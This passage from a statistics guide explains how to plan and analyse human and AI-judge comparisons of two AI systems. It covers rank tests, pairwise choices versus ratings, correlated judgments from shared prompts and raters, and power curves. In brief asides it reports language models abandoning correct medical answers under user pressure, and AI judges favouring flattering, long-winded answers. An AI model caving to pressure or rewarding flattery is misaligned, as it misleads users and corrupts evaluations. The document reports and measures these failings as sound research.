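Rank tests depend less on the spacing between points on the rating scale. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test or the Mann-Whitney test for listeners' ratings. The Mann-Whitney test is for unrelated groups, so it would not use the pairing between two answers to the same prompt. The signed-rank test ranks the paired differences by size and compares the total ranks in favour of each system. It still treats a two-point difference as larger than a one-point difference anywhere on the scale. The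 sign test avoids that assumption by counting only which answer scored higher. If the differences follow a bell curve, the signed-rank test needs about 5% more prompts than a test of the average for the same power, and the sign test needs about 57% more.

None of these tests would solve the problem for the company in the example. If the two systems' scores are independent, the candidate scores higher on 45% of prompts and lower on 10%, so a rank test favours it even more strongly than the average does. The company has to decide for itself how harmful a 1 is, for instance by counting dangerous answers separately, because the order of the scores doesn't show this.

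An ordered probit model handles the spacing in another way. It assumes that raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and convert it to a score by means of cutoffs, which need not be evenly spaced. If $\eta$ is the average perceived quality of a system's answers and $\tau_k$ is the cutoff between scores $k$ and $k+1$, the probability of score $k$ is

$$P(\text{score}=k)=\Phi(\tau_k-\eta)-\Phi(\tau_{k-1}-\eta),$$

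where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The analyst estimates the cutoffs from the data, together with the difference in $\eta$ between the systems.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested how treating the steps between ratings as equal affects power. They fitted ordered probit models to existing ratings of computer-generated text, used the results to simulate new studies, and analysed each one with both an ordinal model and a linear model, which assumes equal steps. The ordinal model detected true differences more often in every setting they plotted. With 50 items, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. The advantage was greatest for small differences and noisy ratings, and it almost disappeared when the ratings varied very little.

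This evidence is too weak to justify halving a company's sample. Howcroft and Rieser generated the data from the ordinal model, so the data were certain to fit that model's assumptions. They ran 100 simulated studies per setting, which leaves a chance error of about 8 percentage points either way when power is 80%. They also didn't report how often each model produced false positives when the systems were equal, and a test with too many false positives would also appear powerful. No simulated participant rated both systems on the same item, so the results may not apply to paired ratings.

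Other researchers, cited in *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), call ordinary tests of averages "perfectly appropriate" for such scales. With several hundred independent prompts, the t-test's false-alarm rate for a difference in average score should be close to 5%, however uneven the steps between scores are, but the average may still be a poor measure of quality. The company could reasonably test the mean paired difference, publish how often each system received each score, and check whether an ordinal model leads to the same conclusion.

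### Choices and ratings compared

A choice records which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose raters perceive the same differences whether they rate or choose, the differences follow a bell curve, and raters who choose declare a tie in the 20% of cases where the answers seem closest. The invented example that requires 942 prompts with paired ratings would then require about 1,260 with choices.

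Seeing the two answers together may make raters' judgments more consistent. If this reduces the variance of the perceived difference by more than about a quarter, choosing between the answers requires fewer prompts than scoring each one. If the variance falls by half, choices require about 630 prompts.

Ratings do better relative to choices when the improvement is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose the candidate is 2 points better on 5% of prompts and equal on the rest, so the average difference is still 0.1 points. Paired ratings then need about 1,090 prompts, while choices need about 2,980 because a large improvement and a slight one both count as one win.

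Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried both formats on the same chatbots in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. They compared BlenderBot3B, which they expected to be the best, with a version free to give shorter replies, a much smaller version, and a version without training on dialogue. Some workers chose between two replies at every turn of a conversation or between two complete conversations. Others talked to one chatbot, marked each reply as good or not, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers converted the ratings to win rates by drawing a random score for each of two chatbots and checking which was higher. The table shows BlenderBot3B's win rates when workers judged which chatbot they preferred.

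| BlenderBot3B against | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations | Mark for each reply | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Version without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Choices were much more sensitive to reply length, and choosing at each turn worked best for the chatbot without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Ratings worked slightly better for the smaller version, but that difference may be due to chance, since each chatbot had only 68 final ratings on average. The turn-by-turn figures also make that method look better than it would if each turn were counted separately, because a whole conversation counts as a win for the chatbot that won more turns. Counting individual turns and leaving out the opening replies lowers the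 93% to 82%.

Smith and colleagues collected each rating from a separate conversation and compared the chatbots' ratings with a test for unrelated groups. They didn't test paired ratings, where the same person rates two answers to the same prompt, and pairing could give more power. Ratings also took less work per question than choices did. Choices took about 6 hours of work per pair of chatbots for each question, such as which one seemed more human. Ratings took about 4.4 hours per chatbot, or 8.8 per pair, and covered three questions at once.

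*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) uses a design closer to the company's. The same professional translators judged the same translations in three formats. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or just said which of two was better. The table shows their agreement on which translation was better, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

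| Languages | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Having translators simply choose between two translations improved agreement only slightly. Having them mark errors in the two side by side helped more, because it made them more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 67.5% of the time, up from 27% when they saw one translation at a time. This consistency should raise the correlation between paired scores, which would reduce the number of prompts needed. The company could therefore show raters both answers and still ask for a separate score for each.

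Song and colleagues estimate that plain choices cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. At that saving, the company's 1,260 choices would cost as much as 840 paired ratings, slightly less than the 942 ratings it needs. But marking errors takes far longer than picking a number from 1 to 5, so the company would probably save less.

The newest comparison more strongly favours having judges choose between two answers instead of scoring each one, but it used AI judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that AI judges often scored particular systems higher or lower than other judges did. With only one judge, adding more prompts can't remove this error. The disagreement almost vanished when the judges chose between two answers, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer was shown first. Showing each pair in both orders cancels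 that advantage.

Greater sensitivity is useful only if raters respond to the quality being measured. Smith and colleagues suggest that length differences stood out more when workers saw both chatbots' replies, so the higher win rates may partly reflect a preference for long answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a similar problem with AI judges asked to assess only whether answers followed instructions. When choosing between two answers, the judges favoured assertive, long-winded and flattering ones. Their scores were more stable when they rated each answer separately. Human raters may behave differently, but the risk is serious when testing an alignment method meant to reduce flattery, because raters choosing between two answers could penalise the candidate for flattering less.

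For overall helpfulness, choices will probably need fewer judgments when the two systems' answers are similar and the improvement is spread over many prompts. Paired ratings are better when a few prompts account for most of the improvement, or when the company needs to know whether either system's answers are acceptable. The company can decide between the formats by running a pilot in which raters score both answers side by side and then choose one. Putting the pilot's variances and tie rate into the two formulas gives the number of prompts each format would need. Both calculations should assume the same true difference, for example a 10-point net win rate and the rating difference that corresponds to it in the pilot.

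## Repeated judgments from the same prompts and raters

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that each judgment comes from a new prompt and a new rater. Real studies reuse both. If three raters see the candidate's answer to a prompt and it contains an obvious mistake, all three will probably vote against it, so the second and third votes add little to the first. A rater who dislikes the candidate's tone may vote against it on many prompts. In both cases the judgments are correlated, and the study is less precise than one with the same number of independent judgments.

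### Effective sample size

The within-prompt correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation between two raters' judgments of the same pair of answers. It is 0 if two raters' judgments of the same prompt match no more often than judgments of different prompts, and 1 if judgments of the same prompt always match.

Suppose $m$ raters judge each prompt and a single judgment has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their total contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of their average:

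$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

For independent judgments the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$, so the correlation multiplies it by $1+(m-1)\rho$. The effective sample size is the number of independent judgments that would give the same precision as the $N$ judgments collected:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose three raters judge each of 300 prompts and the correlation is 0.3. The 900 judgments are equivalent to $900/1.6$, or about 562 independent ones. The first judgment on each prompt gives an effective sample of 300, the second raises it to about 462, and the third to about 562. Adding more raters per prompt could never raise it above $300/0.3=1{,}000$. If the raters had judged 900 different prompts once each, the effective sample would have been 900.

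*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of language models that abandon correct medical answers under pressure from users, uses the same formula to plan a check of an AI judge against human labels. Two people labelled every item. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 between their labels, the second label reduces the variance by only a quarter, whereas an independent one would halve it.

The more raters agree, the less information a second judgment of the same prompt adds. In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit video, 43 human editors made 2,582 judgments and agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.103 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the within-prompt correlation was also about 0.1, three judgments of the same pair of videos were worth about 2.5 independent ones.

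*Timeline-Bench* also estimates how well two sets of judgments would agree on the 16 agents' win-or-tie rates. The expected correlation is 0.63 with one judgment per pair of videos and 0.84 with three. This calculation keeps the pairs the same, so it doesn't show how much the rates would change with new footage. It also assumes that errors in different judgments are independent of one another, although each editor made about 60 judgments on average.

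### Variation between prompts and between raters

To account for raters as well as prompts, an analyst can split the judgment of prompt $i$ by rater $j$ into four parts:

$$Y_{ij}=D+p_i+r_j+e_{ij}.$$

$D$ is the true average difference between the systems. The prompt effect $p_i$ is how much more raters favour the candidate on prompt $i$ than on the average prompt, and the rater effect $r_j$ is how much more rater $j$ favours it than the average rater. The residual $e_{ij}$ contains everything else, including lapses of attention and a rater's fondness for one particular answer. *How Far Are We?* (2026) uses the same structure for scores of mathematical-modelling reports, where the rater effect measures leniency. Pairing removes leniency from a comparison of two systems, but not a rater's preference for one of them.

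If every prompt receives the same number of judgments and every rater does an equal share, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D)=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_P}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_R}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{N},$$

where $n_P$ is the number of prompts, $n_R$ the number of raters and $N$ the number of judgments. The numerators are the variance components.

In an invented example without ties, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so a single judgment has a variance of about 0.25 when the systems are close. A within-prompt correlation of 0.3 means prompts account for $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$ of this. The raters' personal win rates (the share of all possible prompts on which each would prefer the candidate) have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so raters account for $0.1^2 = 0.01$. This leaves 0.165 for the residual. The table shows how precise different designs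 would be.

| Prompts | Judgments per prompt | Raters | Effective sample size | MDE at 80% power (points above 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 10 | 174 | 10.6 |
| 900 | 1 | 10 | 197 | 10.0 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 10 | 244 | 9.0 |
| 300 | 3 | 30 | 326 | 7.8 |
| 900 | 1 | 30 | 417 | 6.9 |
| 900 | 1 | 90 | 662 | 5.4 |

Differences between raters make up only 4% of the variance of a single judgment but 70% of the variance of the estimate in the first row, because the study averages over 300 prompts and 900 residuals but only 10 raters. Tripling the number of raters therefore reduces this variance much more than tripling the number of prompts.

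### The limit set by a small pool of raters

With an unlimited number of prompts, the prompt and residual terms disappear but the rater term remains. For 10 raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error can't fall below $10/\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ points. The MDE is about 2.8 times the standard error, so it can't fall below about 9 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 59%.

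Suppose the average win rate among all potential raters is 56%. If individual raters' win rates follow a bell curve, about 27% of raters prefer the baseline overall. A group of 10 could easily include four or five of them by chance, and having that group judge more prompts would only give a more precise measurement of its unrepresentative preferences.

The actual limit is somewhat higher, because the analyst must also estimate the spread between raters from only 10 people. A t-test on the raters' individual win rates has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 10 points, so this panel would have less than 80% power to detect the company's threshold of 56.25%. Reaching 80% power at that threshold would take at least 20 such raters, even with unlimited prompts.

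The limit is highest with a single rater. In *LH-Bench* (2026), one expert made 135 side-by-side choices between user interfaces that AI agents had built for 31 tasks. These choices can show what that expert prefers, but if other experts' win rates also varied by 10 points, the MDE for experts in general would be at least 28 points. One person's choices also give no information about how much experts vary, so the data are not enough to calculate the correct margin of error for experts in general.

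### False alarms when a few people judge everything

In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) measured how much reusing raters distorts ordinary significance tests. Sixty raters judged summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had five summaries, one from each of four AI systems and one reference. Three raters judged all the summaries for each block of five articles, and nobody worked on more than one block. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much articles and raters vary, then simulated new studies in which all systems were equally good. Each simulated study had 100 articles and three judgments per summary, and only the total number of raters changed.

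When the same three annotators judged everything, ordinary tests had a false positive rate of about 40% instead of the intended 5%. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when 300 annotators judged one article each and the researchers averaged the judgments for each article.

A false-alarm rate of 40% implies that the true standard error is about 2.3 times the one the test uses. In the invented design with 300 prompts and 10 raters, treating the 900 judgments as independent would make two equally good systems appear to differ in about 39% of studies.

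Steen and Markert then simulated systems that really differed and used tests that account for annotator effects. They found that power dropped sharply when there were few annotators, even with the same numbers of articles and judgments. They caution that their absolute power figures are probably too high because they took the size of the differences from their own data. The comparison between designs should be more reliable.

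Readers often can't tell whether a published study has this problem. Of the 95 human evaluations of summaries covered in one survey, only 26 fully described how the work was divided among annotators. A study that reports "100 summaries with three judgments each" could have used anywhere from three annotators to 300.

Small panels are still in use. In *WeVisCut* (2026), three annotators rated videos from three editing systems on the same 100 tasks, which is close to the worst case in the simulations. The new system averaged 4.56 out of 5 for overall preference, and its nearest competitor averaged 3.48. A gap of 1.08 points can be significant even with three raters, provided that the standard deviation of each rater's average gap is below about 0.43 points in a t-test across raters. For a more typical gap of 0.2 points, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.08. The researchers averaged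 the three ratings for each task, which accounts for the correlation within tasks but not for the same three people judging all of them.

Some studies have further levels of grouping. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 243 judgments from 12 raters, three for each of 81 comparisons. The comparisons covered only 39 cases, so judgments of different systems could share a source video. An analysis that grouped judgments only by comparison would not account for this overlap.

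### Analyses that allow for prompts and raters

The simplest remedy is to plan the study so that the judgments fall into independent blocks. In Steen and Markert's layout, no two blocks share an article or an annotator, so an analyst can average each block and run an ordinary test on the 20 averages. The experimenters have to assign the blocks in advance, because independent blocks won't form on a crowdsourcing site that lets people do as many tasks as they like. The method also loses power if there are only a few blocks.

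A mixed-effects model can handle overlapping assignments. It estimates an average difference, called a fixed effect, together with the spread of prompts and raters around it, called random effects. For side-by-side choices without ties, the model could be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{loss})}=\beta+u_{\text{prompt}}+u_{\text{rater}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the candidate's advantage in log odds for a typical prompt and rater, and the model treats the two $u$ terms as random draws from normal distributions. To report a win rate, the analyst has to average the predictions over prompts and raters, because the win rate for a typical prompt and rater differs from the average win rate.

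When raters score each system separately, the model needs a random slope as well as a random intercept. Steen and Markert's model for seven-point ratings uses random intercepts to let raters differ in harshness and random slopes to let them differ in which system they prefer, and it includes both terms for articles too. A model with only random intercepts corrects for harsh raters but still treats one rater's repeated preference for the candidate as independent evidence each time. An analysis of differences between paired scores needs only a random intercept for each rater, because subtracting the scores removes harshness.

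*Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) uses random intercepts for raters and items in its analysis of ratings, but an ordinary binomial test for side-by-side choices. If the teachers each made several choices, the binomial test would produce too many false positives.

Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new dataset from the real one and recalculates the result. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. To preserve the correlation within prompts, the bootstrap must draw whole prompts with all their judgments, as *Why LLMs Give In* does with medical questions. Drawing whole raters preserves the correlation within raters. A study meant to generalize to new prompts and new raters needs to allow for both correlations.

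The analyst can also combine three simple variance estimates for the average difference. The first groups the judgments by prompt, the second groups them by rater, and the third treats them all as independent:

$$V=V_{\text{prompt}}+V_{\text{rater}}-V_{\text{independent}}.$$

The subtraction keeps the residual noise, which is included in both of the first two estimates, from being counted twice. In the example with 300 prompts and 10 raters, the expected variance in squared percentage points is $4.4+12.7-2.8=14.3$, so the standard error is 3.8 points. Grouping only by prompt would give a standard error of 2.1 points and a false-alarm rate of about 28%.

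None of these methods works well with very few raters. If the true win rates of 10 raters have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation in the whole population runs from about 7 to 18 points. In practice the estimate is even less certain, because each rater's true win rate also has to be estimated. A win rate based on 90 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points, which would make a true standard deviation of 10 points look like about 11. A mixed-effects model corrects for this inflation automatically.

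*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends estimating the variance components in a small pilot, then using them to calculate the precision of each candidate design. In its applications, one or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance. The choice of AI judge was the most common of these, and repeating the same judgment mattered much less. The same procedure works for human raters if some pilot prompts have several judgments and each rater judges several prompts. A pilot with one judgment per prompt can't separate the effect of the prompt from residual noise.

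### More prompts or more ratings per prompt

In the formula for the variance of the estimated difference, only the first term depends on how the company divides a fixed number of judgments among prompts. With the same raters and the same total, one judgment on each of 900 prompts is therefore at least as good as three on each of 300. Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion in simulations, where giving each annotator separate articles always produced more power than having several people judge the same ones, especially in small studies. They still don't recommend one article per annotator, because recruiting and instructing each person adds overhead.

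Riley and colleagues tested this with their translation ratings, which covered 181 documents and came from seven raters for English to German and six for English to Chinese. They repeatedly drew smaller studies from these data, with either one rating for each of $n$ documents or two for each of half as many. They measured stability by how often every significant difference in one study pointed the same way in another. Results were consistently more stable with one rating each on more documents. They compared only one and two ratings per document, and warn that untrained raters might give different results.

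For a plain average, judging half as many prompts twice each leaves the total number of judgments the same, so rater noise adds as much variance as before, while the variance from prompts doubles. The researchers' claim that the best division depends on whether raters or documents add more noise therefore isn't quite right in this case. Second ratings could still help researchers find and remove careless raters.

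In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied models that rate material, for instance by scoring how toxic a comment is, and asked which of two models is closer to people's ratings. No available dataset had enough ratings per item, so they fitted distributions to datasets with five ratings per item and simulated larger ones. When they measured each model's absolute error with a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item gave the clearest results. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. When they instead counted the items on which each model was closer, using more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

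That simulation treated ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody rated more than one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed this assumption by resampling real data in which each rater has an identity code. In one dataset, DICES, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations with an AI system. In another, people rated the toxicity of 107,620 social-media comments in batches of 20. The researchers compared a model whose responses matched people's with one in which they had randomly changed some responses.

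Accounting for who gave each rating made differences harder to detect. When 30% of the responses were wrong, Pandita and colleagues needed 2,500 toxicity ratings to detect a difference in accuracy, compared with 500 when they ignored the raters. When 20% were wrong, the difference in accuracy on DICES was significant with 25,000 ratings if they ignored the raters, but still not significant with 50,000 if they accounted for them. The table compares the main results on dividing a budget.

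| Study | Quantity compared | Best use of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Steen and Markert | Average quality of summaries | One judgment per summary |
| Riley and colleagues | Average quality of translations | One rating per document (compared with two) |
| Homan and colleagues | Absolute error against people's ratings | Up to 100 ratings per item |
| Homan and colleagues | Share of items on which a model is closer | More items, fewer ratings |
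| Pandita and colleagues, DICES | Absolute error, tracking raters | 100 ratings per item |
| Pandita and colleagues, toxicity | Absolute error, tracking raters | 20 ratings per item |
| Pandita and colleagues, toxicity | Accuracy against the most common label | One rating per item |

Most of the conflict comes from the quantity compared. For example, suppose ratings of the same item have a standard deviation of 1 point. Model A's average rating matches people's on every item, while model B's is half a point too high on some items and half a point too low on others. With one rating per item from each model and one from a person, the average absolute gap between model and person is 1.13 points for A and 1.20 for B, so chance disagreement obscures nearly all of B's error. Averaging ten ratings per item from each source reduces the gaps to 0.36 points for A and 0.56 for B.

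If each source supplies 1,000 ratings in total, the difference between the models is about 2 standard errors when 1,000 items are rated once each, and about 4.6 when 100 items are rated ten times each. The extra ratings per item help because absolute errors can't cancel out, so a chance error on an item usually makes the gap larger, in whichever direction the error falls. In a comparison of average preference, errors for and against the candidate offset each other across prompts, so the company gains nothing by first making each prompt's result precise.

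This explanation doesn't account for all the results on DICES, where even a difference in accuracy was easiest to detect with 40 ratings per item. That may be because researchers measure accuracy using the most common label for each item, and a few ratings often give the wrong label when raters disagree. Counting the items on which a model is closer also worked best with 100 ratings per item on DICES, contrary to the earlier simulation. The exact best number of ratings is uncertain because the researchers tested only some numbers and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

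The layout of DICES also ties the number of ratings per item to the number of raters. When the researchers resampled it with rater identities, every sampled person rated every sampled item, so one rating per item meant one rater for the whole dataset, and 100 ratings per item meant 100 raters. Some of the benefit from extra ratings may therefore come from having more raters. The company can choose the two numbers separately, for example by having 100 raters but collecting only one judgment per prompt.

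The evidence favours estimating the net win rate with many prompts, many raters and few judgments per prompt. Repeated judgments are worth paying for if the company wants to know how people disagree. A candidate could win two-thirds of judgments because two-thirds of raters prefer it on every prompt, or because everyone prefers it on two-thirds of prompts. The company can't distinguish between these cases with one judgment per prompt. A safety team may care a great deal whether a minority of readers finds a particular answer harmful.

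Repeated judgments also make sense when prompts are expensive. If preparing a prompt and its answers costs $c_P$ and a judgment costs $c_J$, the most precise design for a given budget has about

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_J}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

judgments per prompt, if the number of raters is fixed. With a correlation of 0.3, three judgments per prompt are best when a prompt costs about four times as much as a judgment. That could be true of sensitive prompts that specialists have to write, but it is unlikely for requests drawn from a log of user traffic.

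### Why prompt clustering hardly matters in Chatbot Arena

Lee checked whether correlated votes could explain why small differences in Chatbot Arena are hard to detect. He calculated standard errors in the ordinary way and with votes grouped by prompt. The median ratio between the two standard errors was 1.000, and in 99% of model pairs the ratio was below 1.001. He concluded that correlation is negligible in these data.

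This result follows from Arena users writing their own prompts. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, more than 99.9% of prompts had a single vote, and only one prompt in the whole dataset had two. With one vote per prompt ($m=1$), the multiplier $1+(m-1)\rho$ equals 1 for any correlation. The check therefore shows that Arena prompts rarely repeat for the same pair, but not that two people would disagree about the same answers. In a study with three judgments per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, grouping by prompt would increase the standard error by 26%.

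Lee grouped the votes by prompt but not by voter. Arena draws on a large crowd, so differences between voters may matter little there, but his check doesn't test this. A company that hires 10 or 30 raters can't assume that differences between them matter little in its own data.

Lee also gives a correction for correlated judgments, which treats them all as one large cluster. To match the precision of $n_0$ independent judgments, a study needs

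$$n=\frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1-n_0\rho}.$$

For a win rate of 55%, a correlation of just 0.0001 between all judgments raises the number needed for 90% power from 1,051 to 1,174, and at 0.001 no number is enough. This assumes that some shared influence affects every judgment in the study, as it would if one person made them all. He describes the assumption as conservative, since real data would consist of many small clusters.

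A fixed pool of raters forms several clusters, one per rater, and the company can add more by hiring. In the invented example, two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of $0.01/0.25=0.04$, and judgments by different raters on different prompts have none. Suppose the company wants an effective sample of 500 and uses each prompt once. Under Lee's formula with a correlation of 0.04, one cluster is never worth more than 25 independent judgments, so treating all the judgments as one cluster would make 500 impossible. When each rater is a separate cluster, ten raters' judgments are worth at most 250, but 30 raters can reach 500 with 1,440 judgments, or 48 each, and 100 raters need only 600, or six each.

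## Sensitivity curves for planned and past studies

Sample-size formulas start from a difference and give the number of judgments needed to detect it. Often the budget has already set the number of judgments, and the company wants to know which differences 1,800 judgments can detect. *Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) proposed a simple way to report this, the minimum detectable effect (MDE), which is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power.

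### From the standard error to the MDE

The sample-size formulas for 80% power at the 5% level require a true difference of $1.96+0.84$ standard errors, so

$$\text{MDE} = (1.96+0.84)\times\text{SE} \approx 2.8\times\text{SE}.$$

The multiplier is the same for any design whose estimate roughly follows a bell curve. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* uses it for trials with two unrelated groups, where the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{1/N_C+1/N_T}$. Course material from Northwestern University treats the standard error, power and the MDE as three related measures of a design's sensitivity, and the other two can be calculated from the standard error.

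With $n$ independent decisive judgments, the standard error of the win rate is $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the detectable margin over 50% is about $140/\sqrt n$ percentage points.

| Independent decisive judgments | Detectable margin (points) | Decisive win rate | Same difference as a net win rate, 20% ties | Smallest significant margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 64.0% | 22.4 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 6.3 | 56.3% | 10.0 | 4.4 |
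| 1,000 | 4.4 | 54.4% | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 52.0% | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The last column is always 70% of the detectable margin, because $1.96/2.8=0.70$. For example, a study with 500 decisive judgments has an MDE of 6.3 points, but an observed margin of 4.4 points is significant.

### What the company's study can detect

The company's threshold is a net win rate of 10 points. If each judgment counts as +1, 0 or −1, a 10-point lead with 20% ties gives a single judgment a variance of $0.8-0.1^2=0.79$. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.20 of this comes from prompts, 0.02 from raters and 0.57 from everything else. Individual raters' net win rates then have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the average rater favours the candidate by 10 points, one rater could easily favour it by 24 and another could favour the baseline by 4.

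With 600 prompts, three judgments per prompt and 30 raters, the variance of the estimated net win rate is

$$\frac{0.20}{600}+\frac{0.02}{30}+\frac{0.57}{1800}=0.00132.$$

The standard error is 3.6 points and the MDE is 10.2 points, because the 1,800 judgments carry only as much information as 600 independent ones. Treating all 1,800 as independent would give a standard error of 2.1 points and an MDE of 5.9. The hypothetical result of 10 points is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, compared with 4.7 in the simple test.

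Raters account for half of the variance of the estimate. The table compares the original design with some alternatives.

| Prompts | Judgments per prompt | Raters | Total judgments | MDE (points) | Power at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 30 | 1,800 | 10.2 | 79% |
| 600 | 3 | 60 | 1,800 | 8.8 | 89% |
| 1,200 | 3 | 30 | 3,600 | 8.8 | 89% |
| 1,800 | 1 | 30 | 1,800 | 9.3 | 86% |
| 1,800 | 1 | 60 | 1,800 | 7.7 | 95% |

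The original design just misses the 10-point threshold. Sharing the same 1,800 judgments among 33 raters would meet it. Sharing them among 60 raters would lower the MDE to 8.8 points, about as much as doubling the prompts and paying for another 1,800 judgments. The company would have to recruit and train 30 more people, but each would do half as much work. If prompts from the traffic log cost almost nothing, the last design is better still.

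With 30 raters, the true MDE is a few tenths of a point higher, because the company also has to estimate how much raters differ.

### Drawing and reading a power curve

A power curve shows power against the true difference for one fixed design, and a sensitivity curve shows the MDE against sample size. Both take only a few lines of code, where `Phi` is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value:

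```
vP, vR, vE = 0.20, 0.02, 0.57    # illustrative variance components

se(prompts, per_prompt, raters) =
    sqrt(vP/prompts + vR/raters + vE/(prompts*per_prompt))

# power curve: one design, many true differences
for D from 0 to 0.16:
    plot D against Phi(D / se(600, 3, 30) - 1.96)

# sensitivity curve: one level of power, many sample sizes
for prompts from 100 to 2400:
    plot prompts against 2.8 * se(prompts, 3, 30)
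```

The table gives points on the power curves for two of the company's designs. Power here means the probability of a significant result in the candidate's favour. When the systems are equal, this probability is 2.5%, and a significant result in the baseline's favour is equally likely. The last column shows the power the company would have calculated if it had wrongly treated the judgments as independent.

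| True net win rate (points) | 30 raters | 60 raters | 1,800 judgments treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 9% | 16% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 48% |
| 6 | 38% | 48% | 82% |
| 8 | 60% | 72% | 97% |
| **10 (SESOI)** | **79%** | **89%** | **over 99%** |
| 12 | 91% | 97% | over 99% |
| 14 | 97% | 99% | over 99% |

The company draws a vertical line on the plot at its smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), 10 points, and reads the height of the curve there. With 30 raters, the company has a 79% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. If the candidate is 14 points better, as the engineers expect, the chance is 97%.

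The curve also shows that the study has low power to detect small differences. If the candidate is really 4 points better, four out of five such studies will fail to show it. The company can accept this because a 4-point gain wouldn't justify the switch.

Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of possible effects because the true effect is the hardest input to estimate. A curve covers that range, so the team doesn't have to agree on one guess.

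### Drawing and reading a sensitivity curve

The SESOI is a horizontal line on a sensitivity curve plot. Where the curve is above the line, the study is too small to detect the smallest worthwhile difference with 80% power. The smallest adequate sample is where the curve meets the line. The table shows MDEs in points of net win rate for studies with three judgments per prompt.

| Prompts | 30 raters | 60 raters | Judgments treated as independent |
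|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16.0 | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| 300 | 12.4 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| 600 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,200 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| 2,400 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 7.2 | 5.1 | 0 |

The curve crosses the 10-point line at about 640 prompts (1,930 judgments) with 30 raters and about 415 prompts (1,245 judgments) with 60. A company with 60 raters could therefore collect almost a third fewer judgments than planned and still meet the threshold.

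The shape of the curve shows what limits the study. Doubling the number of raters lowers the MDE by less than a point with 150 prompts, where noise from prompts and individual judgments dominates, and by almost two points with 2,400. The curve for 30 raters is nearly flat at 2,400 prompts, so the company would gain little by buying more judgments from the same people.

If the threshold were 5 points, no number of prompts would be enough with 60 raters. The company would need at least 63 raters even with unlimited prompts, and several times as many for a study of reasonable size. The curve for independent judgments doesn't show this limit because it keeps falling towards zero.

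Lee uses a third kind of plot, which he calls a detectability curve. For a fixed pair of systems, it shows the probability of detecting their difference as the number of judgments grows. He draws it by repeatedly sampling at random from the existing votes on the pair and counting how often the test is significant. The curve can show how much smaller a past study could have been. To use it for planning, the company would have to assume that the new pair differs by as much as the old one.

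### How much depends on the assumed components

The variance components are guesses until the company has pilot data. The table varies one component at a time and adjusts the residual so that the total stays at 0.79. All designs have 600 prompts and 1,800 judgments.

| Assumption | MDE with 30 raters | MDE with 60 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Original components | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| Prompts 0.10 instead of 0.20 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
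| Prompts 0.30 instead of 0.20 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
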